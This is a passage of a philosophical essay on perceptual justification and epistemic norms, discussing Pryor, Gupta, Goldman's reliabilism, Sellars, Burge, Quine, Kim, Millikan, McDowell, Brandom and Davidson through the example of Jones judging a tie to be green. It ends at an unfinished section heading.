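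He looks, and the tie looks green. The tie would look green in 21 cases out of 100, and in 20 of those it is green, so the chance that it is green rises from 20 per cent to about 95 per cent. In the remaining case there is a trick, so the chance that there is no trick falls from 99 per cent to about 95 per cent. The experience makes the trick more likely because the trick would make the tie look green.

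The experience therefore cannot entitle Jones to dismiss the trick. If the tie is green, it isn't a white tie under a green lamp, so he can't be more confident that it is green than that there is no trick. So he seems to have needed some justification for dismissing the trick before he looked, which Pryor denies.

The arithmetic correctly shows that the trick must be unlikely to begin with if Jones is to end up confident, but it doesn't show that Jones must have a *reason* for considering it unlikely. A dogmatist could reply that people may ignore such possibilities until something suggests them. But then the justification depends on more than the experience, since someone who reasonably thought trick lamps were common could have the same experience without being justified.

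### Gupta and the view Jones starts with

Anil Gupta makes this dependence central to his account in *Conscious Experience* (2019). He argues that an experience justifies moving from a view the person already has to a judgment, rather than justifying the judgment on its own. If Jones thinks the light is normal and his eyes are good, his experience makes it reasonable for him to judge that the tie is green. If he thinks a green lamp is shining on a white tie, the same experience makes it reasonable to judge that the tie is white.

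A valid form of argument works in a similar way. It determines what we may conclude if we accept certain premises, but it doesn't determine what we should believe. Nor is it a further premise, because if we had to add every rule of inference to the premises, we would need another rule to get from the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end. So something can help justify a belief without being one of the claims that support it.

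This is an attractive compromise. Gupta agrees with Sellars that an experience establishes nothing by itself, and with Alston that it does more than cause beliefs. But Jones's judgment is now only as good as the view he started with. A man convinced that all ties are white, whatever color they look, is reasonable by his own standards when he judges every tie he sees to be white.

In an earlier book, *Empiricism and Experience* (2006), Gupta answered that experience also changes the views themselves. As people with different starting points revise their views over a long series of experiences, the views may converge. If every acceptable starting point would lead to the same judgment, the judgment no longer depends on where anyone began. This answer depends heavily on which starting points count as acceptable. A sufficiently rigid view could survive any experience, so Gupta has to exclude such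 views on other grounds, for instance their rigidity itself.

If Gupta is right, the content premise is at best half true. Jones's experience can't justify his belief about the tie by itself, but it can help justify the belief without being a claim.

### Goldman's reliable processes

Alvin Goldman looked at how Jones's belief came about, whereas the philosophers discussed so far looked for something in Jones's mind that could support it. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman noted that people usually consider a belief unjustified if it comes from wishful thinking, guesswork or a hasty generalization, and justified if it comes from clear perception, good memory or sound reasoning. The processes in the first group tend to produce false beliefs and those in the second tend to produce true ones. He concluded that this tendency determines whether a belief is justified.

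Some processes, such as reasoning, start from beliefs. Even the best reasoning leads to falsehoods if it starts from them, so Goldman asks only that such a process be *conditionally* reliable, which means that it tends to give true results when the beliefs it starts from are true. His theory then has two main rules:

- If a reliable process that doesn't start from beliefs produces a belief, the belief is justified.
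- If a conditionally reliable process produces a belief, the belief is justified provided that the beliefs it started from were justified.

The second rule covers Jones's belief that the tie will go with his jacket, which he infers partly from his belief that the tie is green. The first rule covers his belief that the tie is green, assuming that this belief comes from light entering his eyes and the processing that follows, including N. The first rule also stops the regress, because this process doesn't start from beliefs that would themselves need justification.

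Goldman added that a belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the person would have led him to give it up. This qualification deals with people who ignore what they know. Suppose Jones remembers that the shop has green lamps but doesn't think about it. If thinking about it would have changed his mind, his belief isn't justified.

On this theory, a neural process can make a belief justified without being anyone's *reason* for it. Similarly, a witness's good eyesight helps make her testimony trustworthy, even if she doesn't testify about it and has never had it tested. Goldman says that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified or being able to say why. So his theory contradicts the content premise if "justify" means *make justified*, but he doesn't need to deny the premise if "justify" means *be a reason for*.

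This doesn't mean that physiology alone justifies Jones's belief. A process's reliability depends on how often it leads to true beliefs, and the physiologist's record of firing rates doesn't include this. If Jones had spent his life in a town where hidden lamps made most white things look green, the same firing would have produced mostly false beliefs that things were green.

That example also suggests an objection to Goldman's simple theory. Someone could have experiences exactly like Jones's that come from a deceiving demon. None of his perceptual processes would be reliable, yet he seems as reasonable as Jones in what he believes. Goldman's simple theory implies that he has no perceptual justification at all, whereas Pryor thinks that perceptual justification would remain however unreliable our experiences were.

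### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The best-known objections to reliabilism describe people whose beliefs come from reliable processes but seem unjustified. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), Laurence BonJour gives the example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is.

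BonJour considers whether Norman believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief, and an unreasonable belief can't make another belief reasonable. If he doesn't, he has no idea how he could know where the President is, so he ought to drop his belief about the President's location. Either way, it is an accident from Norman's own point of view that he is right.

Keith Lehrer tells a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly implants a device containing an accurate thermometer and a tiny computer in the head of Mr Truetemp. The device makes him think about the temperature at regular intervals, and he accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from or ever checking them. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but does not *know* the temperature. The case is a good test of the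 thermometer view because an actual thermometer causes Truetemp's thoughts.

Goldman had two main replies to the Norman example. In 1986 he suggested that Norman should have reasoned that people don't normally have such powers, and that he would probably have noticed some sign of his own if he had one. Norman would then fail a version of Goldman's qualification. But BonJour had stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way, so this reply partly changes the example. It works better as an explanation of why the example misleads us, since it is hard to imagine an ordinary adult with no evidence about clairvoyance.

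Goldman later proposed that people judge beliefs by comparing their origins with a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance reminds them of fortune-tellers, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when told that he is reliable. Goldman's account may well describe how people judge such cases, but it doesn't show whether their judgments are correct.

Jack Lyons, another reliabilist, has a reply that fits Truetemp better. In *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009), he says that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs. The belief must also come from a system that developed in the person through some combination of learning and innate tendencies, as eyesight does. A device that a surgeon installed last week doesn't qualify, and neither does Norman's sudden power, on most ways of filling in the story. These are the right results,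 but it is less clear why a system's history should matter. Someone whose hearing comes from a cochlear implant also relies on a device that a surgeon installed, and she seems justified in believing that the telephone is ringing. Lyons could point out that she had to learn to use the implant.

People's reactions to the Truetemp case are also unstable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that readers were more willing to say Truetemp knew the temperature if they had just read about someone whose lucky guess clearly wasn't knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge. We probably shouldn't reject a theory because of this case alone.

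Some cases seem to favour reliabilism. In *Radical Externalism* (2020), Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab background who has dinner with a friend's family. The friend's father is polite, but Nour comes away convinced that he is prejudiced against Arabs. Like Norman, she can't say what supports her belief. In fact the father is prejudiced, and Nour is unconsciously but reliably sensitive to signs of it. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified, and many readers will agree.

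BonJour could reply that Nour did see and hear the father, and probably knows that she has been right about such things before. This is a good reply if she does know it. But if a belief is justified only when the person who holds it can defend it, then people whose experiences have made them perceptive but not articulate will often be unjustified in believing what they are good at noticing.

BonJour requires people to have reasons for their beliefs because he thinks justification is a matter of responsibility. In his view, someone who believes a thing without a good reason to think it true is neglecting his duty to pursue the truth. Alston objects that this assumes we can choose what to believe. When I see a truck coming down the street, I can't decide not to believe that it is coming. He adds that even if we have duties about belief, we don't necessarily violate them whenever we lack reasons.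 One such duty might be to avoid forming perceptual beliefs in bad conditions, and a person can fulfil it because the conditions are in fact good.

### Infants, dogs and Sellars's second thoughts

Sellars holds that observational knowledge requires both being reliable and knowing that one is. He can therefore easily explain why Norman and Truetemp lack it, since both are reliable but neither knows that he is. Jones meets both requirements and has observational knowledge.

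Brandom thinks this demand for self-knowledge is a mistake, because Jones would then have to infer the colour of the tie from his own tendency to call it green. McDowell replies that Jones can defend his claim without making it the conclusion of an inference. If the shopkeeper challenges him, he can say, "This is a good light for telling colours by looking." This helps show that he is entitled to his claim, but he plainly didn't work out from the light that the tie is green. So Jones can rely on his knowledge of the light when he sees the colour, and still know the colour by observation.

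This removes one objection to Sellars's requirement, but not the objection that too few creatures meet it. Alston thinks infants and dogs obviously learn about their surroundings by perception. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead seems to know that the lead is in his hand, yet it has no opinion about its own reliability. Adults often can't meet the requirement either. Alston says he frequently knows that his wife is upset without being able to say how he can tell. He suspects that Sellars was describing only people who reflect critically on their beliefs, and he warns against confusing epistemology with its subject matter. A person can digest food without knowing about enzymes, even though someone studying digestion has to know about them.

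McDowell partly accepts the objection. He agrees with Sellars that only speakers are in the space of reasons in the strict sense, but he sees no need to deny that other animals' awareness of their surroundings is knowledge. Both a dog's awareness of the lead and Jones's awareness of the tie would then count as knowledge, and Sellars's account would apply only to Jones's. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that to call *any* state knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons.

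Sellars later credited animals with greater mental abilities. In his 1981 essay *Mental Events*, which shares its title with an essay by Davidson, he allowed that animals represent their surroundings. An animal can have something like a map of where it is and use it to guide what it does. Such systems can evolve by natural selection, as in bees, and human beings are born with a primitive one. He also allowed that an animal's representation can have propositional form, since it can pick out a thing and characterize it. But the animal lacks logical words such as "not" and "if". It may go from representing smoke to representing fire nearby, but it can't consider the general principle that where there is smoke there is fire.

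This is a change from the 1956 essay, in which all awareness of facts depended on language. Animals still can't justify anything, so the change doesn't imply that Sellars now thought they had knowledge in his original sense. But it weakens the use others made of his work. If a bee's nervous system can represent that there is nectar to the south, then a creature's states can have propositional content even if it doesn't take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A neural state could therefore satisfy the content premise in a creature that has no reasons.

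### Burge on warrant without reasons

Tyler Burge thought that Sellars and his followers made perceptual knowledge far too intellectual. In *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003), he divides warrant, his general word for what makes it right to hold a belief, into two kinds. *Justification*, in Burge's narrower sense, is warrant by reasons that are accessible to the believer. *Entitlement* is warrant that the believer need not be able to understand or even think about. A four-year-old who sees a green tie can be entitled to believe that it is green, although she has no idea that she is entitled.

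Entitlement differs from reliability in that it depends partly on the perceptual system's history. Burge thinks that what a perceptual state represents is determined partly by past interactions between the perceiver, or her ancestors, and the things it represents. Entitlement depends on whether the perceptual system is reliable in the *normal* environment, the one in which its states came to represent what they do. So Burge can say that Jones would keep his entitlement if a demon began deceiving him tomorrow. This view also suggests a way to distinguish Jones from Truetemp, whose thoughts about the temperature come from a device and not from a perceptual system with this kind of history.

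Burge thinks that perceptual states have no propositional content and are not reasons, but that they still contribute to warrant. If he is right, the content premise is true only of justification in his narrower sense. N might be part of a perceptual state that entitles Jones to believe that the tie is green, but the physiologist couldn't know this from her record of his brain alone. She would also need to know what states of that kind represent and how well they work in normal surroundings.

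Jones's entitlement to his belief doesn't give him an answer if the shopkeeper asks how he knows. He needs reasons for that, and he has some because he knows about lighting and his own eyesight. The four-year-old may be just as entitled to her belief about the tie, but if asked the same question, she can only say that it is green.

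## Can the norms of justification be reduced to natural facts?

According to the no-derivation premise, a physiological description of a state doesn't attribute content or correctness to it, and nobody can derive either from the description. This could mean only that the physiologist's record of Jones's brain doesn't settle the content or correctness of his states. It could also mean that no natural facts settle them, even if we add facts about Jones's surroundings, his upbringing and the evolution of his eyes. Sellars made this broader claim, but the objection requires only the narrow one. Goldman could accept the narrow claim, since a record of firing rates doesn't show how often a process leads to true beliefs.

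Sellars rejected such a reduction in section 5 of his 1956 essay, while discussing philosophers who analysed the sensing of a colour patch as a relation between that patch and others, such as being next to them or regularly occurring with them. He thought it "a radical mistake" to suppose that epistemic facts could be analysed completely into non-epistemic ones, "with no matter how lavish a sprinkling of subjunctives and hypotheticals". In his view, even if we add to our description of Jones what he would have said if the tie had been blue, and what he would do if the shopkeeper objected, we still have not said that he knows anything. Sellars compared the mistake to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics.

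### Moore's open question

The phrase "naturalistic fallacy" comes from G. E. Moore, who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in natural terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant, which nobody needs to ask. But people can sensibly ask whether it is good to enjoy a rival's failure, even when they know it is pleasant. Moore concluded that the two words differ in meaning, and he thought the same test would rule out any other natural definition.

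The test seems to work just as well on "justified". Norman's clairvoyance reliably produces true beliefs, yet people who understand both "reliable" and "justified" still disagree about whether his belief about the President is justified.

Moore's argument has two weaknesses. First, a correct definition may not be obvious. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves for centuries before anyone defined continuity satisfactorily, and a student can understand both the word and the definition and still wonder whether they match. Second, two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "the evening star" and "the morning star" do. Lightning was always an electrical discharge, but this was still an open question when Benjamin Franklin proposed his experiments with it. Being justified might similarly be a natural property, even if thinking about the word would never reveal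 which one.

Franklin, though, had evidence that lightning is an electrical discharge, since both flash, melt metal and kill animals. Someone who identifies justification with a natural property likewise has to show that the property does what justification does, which includes determining what a person may believe and what others may criticize him for believing. A property that left this unexplained might merely accompany justification. So Moore didn't refute the naturalist, but he did show that a definition isn't enough.

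### Settling for psychology

W. V. Quine thought that epistemologists should change their subject, or at least their method. In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) says that empiricists had hoped to prove truths about physical objects from truths about sense experience, and to translate talk of objects into talk of experience. David Hume had already given up on the first goal, because even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed. Rudolf Carnap came closest to the second, in a 1928 book. Quine thinks the translation fails because a single statement about objects seldom has consequences for experience without the help of other statements. If a chemist predicts that a liquid will turn blue and it stays clear, she can blame her theory or the label on the bottle.

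Having given up on translation, Quine sees no point in inventing an orderly route from experience to science when we could find out which route people actually take. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asks. The epistemologist would study how a human being receives patterns of light at the eyes and eventually produces a description of the world. Critics had called this circular, because psychology is one of the sciences that need justifying. Quine replies that the circularity is harmless once nobody hopes to derive science from something firmer. He borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while it is afloat.

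Philosophers have long disputed which comes first in knowledge, the flat pattern of light on the retina or the solid object a person is aware of seeing. Quine suggests that whichever is causally nearer to the sensory receptors comes first. By this test, neural state N comes before T, Jones's thought that the tie is green. But this order doesn't show whether N supports T. For example, pressing on an eyeball acts directly on the receptors, but the flashes it produces are poor evidence of anything in the room.

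Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, agrees with Quine about the two failures, which he doubts surprised most epistemologists, but objects to what Quine concludes from them. Quine had ruled out only one way of justifying science, deducing it from certainties. Philosophers could still start from beliefs that are merely credible, allow inferences that make their conclusions probable, or let beliefs support one another. Quine instead asks them to give up the question of justification itself. Kim argues that they would then have to give up knowledge too, since a belief has to be justified to be knowledge.

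Kim requires epistemologists to state the criteria of justified belief without using normative words. Saying that a belief is justified if there is "adequate evidence" for it is only a "promissory note" until we say what makes evidence adequate. Kim also holds that epistemic appraisal *supervenes* on natural facts, meaning that two beliefs can't differ in how justified they are unless they also differ in some natural respect. This is hard to deny. If Jones had a twin with the same brain, history and surroundings, it would be very strange if only one of them were justified in believing that the tie was green. But this dependence doesn't by itself let us deduce which beliefs are justified from natural facts. Similarly, whether a joke is funny presumably depends on the words, the timing and the audience, but nobody could deduce that it is funny from a transcript with timings.

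Kim adds that we can't even say what someone believes without a normative idea of rationality. Suppose a man says that the tie is green, has no colour and is longer than itself. A psychologist trying to record the beliefs his sensory stimulation had produced would not know what to write down. She could record the sounds he made, but then she would no longer be studying how people arrive at a theory of the world.

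Kim may have made Quine seem more radical than he was. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that Quine engaged in normative epistemology both early and late in his career. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* describes his project, which aims to clarify science from within, as a "re-orientation" of the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that he accepted standards of evidence and thought the natural sciences display them best. He denied only that philosophers have a separate standpoint from which to set standards for science.

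In a 1986 reply to Morton White, Quine called normative epistemology a branch of engineering, the technology of finding the truth. "You should use a large sample" would then be like "You should use a thicker cable." In both cases, natural facts determine what works, and the "should" comes from the person's goal.

This is the most defensible version of Quine's view, and it probably covers most advice about scientific method. But in 2003 Thomas Kelly pointed out that people have reasons to believe things they don't want to know. Suppose a woman is looking forward to a film and a stranger tells her how it ends. She wanted *not* to have a true belief about the ending, but she now has an excellent reason to believe what he said. Her reason doesn't depend on her goals the way the need for a thicker cable depends on someone wanting a bridge.

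### Churchland and the gas law

Paul Churchland went further and suggested that neuroscientists might one day replace the whole vocabulary of belief and desire. Critics replied that this vocabulary contains standards of rational thinking, which a theory of neurons would leave out. Churchland answered them in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981).

We expect someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, to believe that q unless he is confused or distracted. This generalization relies on a logical relation between propositions, just as the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between the numbers that measure pressure, volume and temperature, and nobody thinks that gases follow norms. According to Churchland, norms come in only because people value most, though not all, of the patterns of thought that ordinary psychology describes. For example, we expect a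 man who wants something with all his heart to be shattered when he learns that he can't have it, but we don't regard this as an achievement of reason. Churchland thought that a better understanding of the brain might lead people to value better patterns.

Churchland is right that a logical relation doesn't by itself tell anyone what to believe. If Jones's beliefs imply that the moon is made of cheese, he should probably give up one of them. But when real gases turned out to depart from the simple gas law at high pressure, physicists corrected the law, whereas we correct Jones himself when he fails to draw an obvious conclusion. Churchland could reply that correcting people is just part of valuing the pattern, but he would then have to explain what makes one pattern better than another. If he means that a brain with the better pattern predicts events more successfully, he has returned to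 Quine's view of epistemology as engineering, and he faces the same problem with the woman who didn't want to know how the film ended.

### From what ought to be to what people do

Sellars wanted to keep the norms and still be a thoroughgoing naturalist. O'Shea describes his position as the view that norms are "logically (or, conceptually) irreducible but causally (or, explanatorily) reducible". An example shows how both could be true. An anthropologist might study a village where people take off their shoes before entering a temple. She describes how parents teach the custom and how neighbours react to anyone who ignores it. Her explanation can cover everything the villagers do and say about shoes without stating or implying that anyone ought to take them off.

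Sellars gives the same sort of explanation for the norms of language and thought, beginning with a distinction between what ought to *be* and what somebody ought to *do*. In a 1969 essay, he gave the example that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can't obey this rule, but the person responsible for the clock can mend it. Similarly, it ought to be the case that English speakers respond to red things in good light by saying or thinking "This is red". A small child can't obey that rule either, because he doesn't know it.

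In Sellars's account, his parents do know that children ought to respond in this way. They infer that they, as trainers, ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about, so they encourage and correct him.

Over time, the responses that fit the pattern become more common and the others die out, though the child isn't trying to produce the pattern. Sellars calls the result "pattern-governed" behaviour and compares it to the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped without any bee having a plan. But the child's trainers had the rule in mind and acted on it, so the rule helps to explain what the child says even though he has never thought of it.

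According to Sellars, children gradually learn to talk about things and to talk about talk at the same time. He warns against thinking that they learn to criticize what people say only after they have mastered talking about things.

Inferences are also pattern-governed. Sellars imagines one man who goes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". A second man reasons that he is entitled to say the first sentence and therefore the second, and then says the second. Only the first man infers one sentence from the other. The second works out what he may say and then decides to say it. Nobody decides in this way to make an inference, or to see that there is a burglar in the next room.

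The distinction between rules about what to do and rules about what ought to be gives Sellars a reply to Alston's point that we can't choose whether to believe that a truck is coming down the street. If epistemic norms were rules about what to do, they would seem to require such a choice. But a rule about what ought to be doesn't require one. For example, a clock can strike at the wrong time even though it doesn't choose when to strike.

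### How a norm takes hold

At each step, Sellars's explanation refers to people who *think* that something ought to be so, but it never requires them to be right. According to O'Shea, Sellars thought of "ought" as a generalized form of a community's "we shall", which has effects like any other intention. The explanation can therefore be purely causal, but it would also work for bad norms.

A village of gamblers could teach its children to expect tails after four heads. The adults would look pleased when a child did so and correct him when he didn't. The children would grow up to criticize anyone who reasoned differently, and would later teach the rule to their own children. Children learn colour words through the same steps. We could explain how the gamblers' rule took hold, but it would still be a bad rule. Gauker's complaint that Sellars gives no basis for evaluating such inferences is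 strongest here.

A fuller history might distinguish addition from the gamblers' rule about tails. Traders who add badly lose money, which is partly why parents go on teaching addition as they do. The gamblers' rule may have survived only because nobody kept a record of the tosses. Learning this should increase our confidence in addition and reduce the gamblers' confidence in their rule. But we would learn it by counting coins and comparing results, which relies on arithmetic and induction. The history of a norm can therefore support its authority only for someone who already accepts other norms.

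Sellars might reply that a person who asks about a norm's authority isn't asking for one more fact. Klemick interprets Sellars's ethics this way in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*. He argues that, for Sellars, to say that people ought to do something is to express a collective intention, which derives from a shared commitment to the general welfare. (Quasi-realists hold that moral statements express attitudes but can still properly be called true.) We could extend this account to beliefs. A woman who tells a gambler that he shouldn't expect tails would be expressing her community's intention to reason in ways that lead to the truth.

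If so, Moore's open question has a simple explanation. Describing a belief's origins, in however much detail, is not the same as intending, so the question of what to believe will always seem to remain. We don't need to suppose that "justified" names a further property outside nature.

The gambler who doesn't share the intention poses a difficulty. He has broken the community's rule, but it is less clear that he has made a mistake by any standard *he* has to accept. In practice, we can usually persuade him by appealing to something else he cares about. He wants to win, and his rule will lead him to accept poor odds on tails. The woman who didn't want to know the end of the film is a harder case, since nothing she wanted depended on believing the stranger.

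### The hoverfly and the well-brought-up child

Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars at Yale, tries to explain correctness through a history that doesn't require trainers. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's proper function, roughly, as what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump is still *supposed* to. Things can also be supposed to do what they rarely do, as sperm are supposed to fertilize eggs even though very few ever reach one.

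Millikan later applied this to following rules, using the example of the male hoverfly. When a speck crosses his field of view, he turns at an angle that would put him on course to meet a passing female. If he darts after a falling leaf, his nervous system may have worked just as it always does, but he hasn't achieved what the mechanism is for. The difference between what the fly does and what he is supposed to do therefore comes entirely from natural history. Similarly, a state of a bee's nervous system might represent nectar to the south because earlier states of that kind helped bees when there was nectar to the south. The state is then false when there is no nectar there.

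If Millikan is right, natural facts settle what some states represent and whether they are correct, so the broad claim is false. The narrow claim survives. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's account its brain states have no functions and no content, even though a physiologist would describe the copy and Davidson identically. Many philosophers find it absurd that the copy would have no thoughts, but anyone who accepts that conclusion has to agree that content can't be derived from physiology alone.

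Even if natural selection explains what makes a belief true or false, it doesn't yet explain what makes a belief justified. Suppose that patients who expected to recover did so more often, and that selection therefore favoured hopeful beliefs. A sick man's hope would then be doing what it was selected to do, but it would still be unjustified if he had just read test results suggesting that he wouldn't recover. Millikan could say that the hope isn't doing the proper job of a belief, which is to match the facts. But a reckless guess that happened to be true would match the facts too. She needs to add a condition about evidence or reliability, and the history of selection doesn't obviously provide one.

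McDowell thinks that nobody needs to reduce norms to other natural facts. Valencia (2025) explains in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World* that McDowell denies that nature contains only what the natural sciences describe. Human beings acquire language and culture through upbringing, or *Bildung* (German for education and the formation of character), and their ability to respond to reasons becomes "second nature". A well-brought-up person who sees a friend crying sees a reason to stay with him. She acquired this ability in the ordinary course of growing up, and there is nothing supernatural about it.

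McDowell also denies that we must validate our norms from outside before we may trust them. In *Mind and World*, he uses the same image as Quine, a sailor rebuilding his boat at sea. Quine uses it to describe how epistemologists work on science with scientific tools, while McDowell uses it to explain that we can examine any of our standards, but only by relying on others.

This seems right about trust, since people were entitled to rely on arithmetic long before anyone studied how children learn it. But the gamblers' children acquire a second nature too. McDowell can say that these children have learned to see reasons that aren't there, and that a long enough record of coin tosses would show this. He would be relying on our norms, as he thinks anyone must. We might still ask what causes one upbringing to make children sensitive to evidence and another to make them blind to it, and something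 like Millikan's history could help answer that.

Valencia describes the debate between Sellars and McDowell as a stalemate over whether philosophers should try to fit norms into a scientific account at all. The stalemate may be partly avoidable, because we can trust the results of a good upbringing while still looking for its causes.

### Left-wing and right-wing Sellarsians

Brandom (2026), in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, recalls that Rorty divided Sellars's admirers into right and left wings, labels he took from Hegel's followers. The right-wingers start from Sellars's remark, in section 41 of "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", that science is the measure of all things in describing and explaining the world. Brandom counts Millikan, Churchland and Jay Rosenberg among them. The left-wingers, who include Rorty, McDowell and Brandom himself, start from the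 space of reasons in section 36. Rorty hoped the two wings would settle their differences more amicably than the left and right Hegelians had.

Brandom argues that some concepts are used for something other than describing. In an example he takes from Kant's reading of Newton, someone who gave up the claim that force equals mass times acceleration would no longer mean quite the same thing by "force" and "mass". So when we say that force *must* equal mass times acceleration, we are making explicit a rule for reasoning with those words. On Brandom's reading, Sellars thought that words such as "ought", "means" and "believes" also make explicit something about the practice of describing things. If so, it is a mistake to look for a peculiar fact that "justified" describes, and also a mistake to conclude, when nobody finds one, that nothing is justified. Brandom calls the source of both mistakes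 the "descriptivist fallacy".

If he is right, we shouldn't be surprised that physiology doesn't yield norms, since even a complete description contains no instructions about what to do. But Brandom also notes that a single concept can have both descriptive and prescriptive uses. The word "justified" probably has both. Someone who calls Jones's belief justified endorses it and also gives her listeners some idea of how he came to hold it.

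Seibt (2016), in *How to Naturalize Sensory Consciousness and Intentionality within a Process Monism*, argues that the causal and the normative are the ends of a spectrum rather than two separate regions, with processes in between that are regulated in increasingly complex ways. On her reading of Sellars, norms are conceptually irreducible only for the time being, because scientists have until recently thought of causes as mechanical. This fits the way children learn to speak, since they move gradually from making noises to making claims. But more complex regulation doesn't by itself make a process more correct. An elaborate thermostat can hold a greenhouse at exactly the temperature it is set to, even if that temperature is wrong for the plants.

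The two wings sometimes agree on the no-derivation premise. The philosopher Frances Egan, whose proposal in *Deflating Mental Representation* counts as right-wing, accepts that content doesn't follow from the causal account. She argues that scientists can explain how the brain keeps a person in touch with her surroundings without ascribing content to brain states. Suppose a circuit in Jones's visual cortex compares light from the tie with light from the things around it. On Egan's view, the theory proper gives the mathematical function the circuit computes and the causes that make it do so. Calling the result an estimate of the tie's colour adds a "gloss", which helps people see what the circuit contributes. The causal processes direct Jones's activity at the tie, but only the gloss makes the estimate correct or incorrect.

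Chirimuuta opens *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* with the passage from section 5 of Sellars's essay. She agrees with Egan that attempts to reduce content to causes have failed, but they disagree about what to conclude. Egan has some sympathy with those who expect that a finished science of the mind won't include content, and she would choose the scientific picture over the everyday one if she had to. Chirimuuta replies that scientists restricted themselves to causal relations from the start, so they haven't discovered that there are no others.

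This is a good reply to anyone who would argue from the physiologist's record that Jones has no reasons. Chirimuuta also argues that if reasons must be kept out of causal explanations, then causal explanations should not interfere with reasons either. This goes too far if it means that findings about causes never affect what people ought to believe. If the physiologist finds that Jones often gets colours wrong under the shop's new lamps, he ought to trust his eyes less there. But she can't derive this "ought" from her measurements alone. She also needs the norm that people shouldn't rely on reports they know to be unreliable, which she and Jones accepted before she took any measurements.

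## Do reasons cause beliefs and actions, or does the brain do all the work?

If reasons never caused anything, causal explanations could hardly interfere with them. Many philosophers once held that reasons do not cause actions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of his kneeling. Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work had led many of them to think that such an explanation gives the point of an action, much as a chess player can explain sacrificing a pawn by calling it a gambit.

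Davidson persuaded most philosophers otherwise with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that a reason shows the point of an action, but argued that it must also cause the action. If he is right, Jones's reasons are among the causes of what he does, and they may have to compete with causes in his brain.

### Having a reason and acting on it

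In Davidson's account, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants to light the room, and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson thinks she has done only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. Her desire to light the room explains why she flipped the switch, but it isn't her reason for alerting the prowler.

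People often have more reasons than they act on. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, gives the example of a coach who has two reasons to put his daughter into a game. It is her turn, and he would like her to score the winning goal. He never shows favouritism, so he puts her in only because it is her turn. His wish for her to score would make just as much sense of what he did, but it isn't why he did it. On Davidson's view, he acted for the first reason and not the second because only the thought about her turn caused him to act.

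A. I. Melden had tried to explain actions without appealing to causes. His example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought we understand what the driver is doing once we see that he is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how. Davidson replied that this leaves open why the driver raised his arm, since all of it could be true of a driver who was waving to a friend.

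Some of Davidson's opponents argued that wanting to turn on a light can't cause someone to turn it on, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect and these two seem to be connected by the meanings of the words. Davidson answered that such connections depend on how we describe events, while causation does not. If a spark caused a fire, it is trivially true that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark still caused it. Others argued that causes require laws, and that there is no law that people who want light flip switches. Davidson pointed out that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law has to cover the two events, but it may use different terms, perhaps those of neurology or physics.

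These replies remove obstacles to the causal view, but the positive case for it, as Davidson acknowledged, depends on the lack of a satisfactory alternative. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, offers an alternative because she thinks Davidson's answer makes it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. The coach was presumably thinking about whose turn it was, not about his own attitudes. But any alternative has to explain why the thought that it was her turn moved him and the hope of a goal did not.

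### Two jurors

The same distinction applies to belief. In another of Moore's examples, two jurors hear substantial evidence that a defendant is innocent. One believes the defendant is innocent because of the evidence. The other remains undecided until he reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people, and then he believes it too. Both have propositional justification, since both heard the evidence, but only the first has doxastic justification, because that juror's belief is based on the evidence.

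Most philosophers who write about the basing relation explain this difference causally. The evidence produced the first juror's belief, and the horoscope produced the second's.

But something can cause a belief without being anyone's reason for it. In *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons*, Turri imagines an evil genius who deceives a man into believing he is sitting in his office. The deception helps explain why the man believes this, but it isn't *his* reason. Turri argues that the reasons for which people hold beliefs are mental states, such as experiences and other beliefs, rather than propositions or facts outside the mind. This view fits the causal account, on which the first juror's state of mind causes her verdict and the content of that state supports it.

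### The spilled tea

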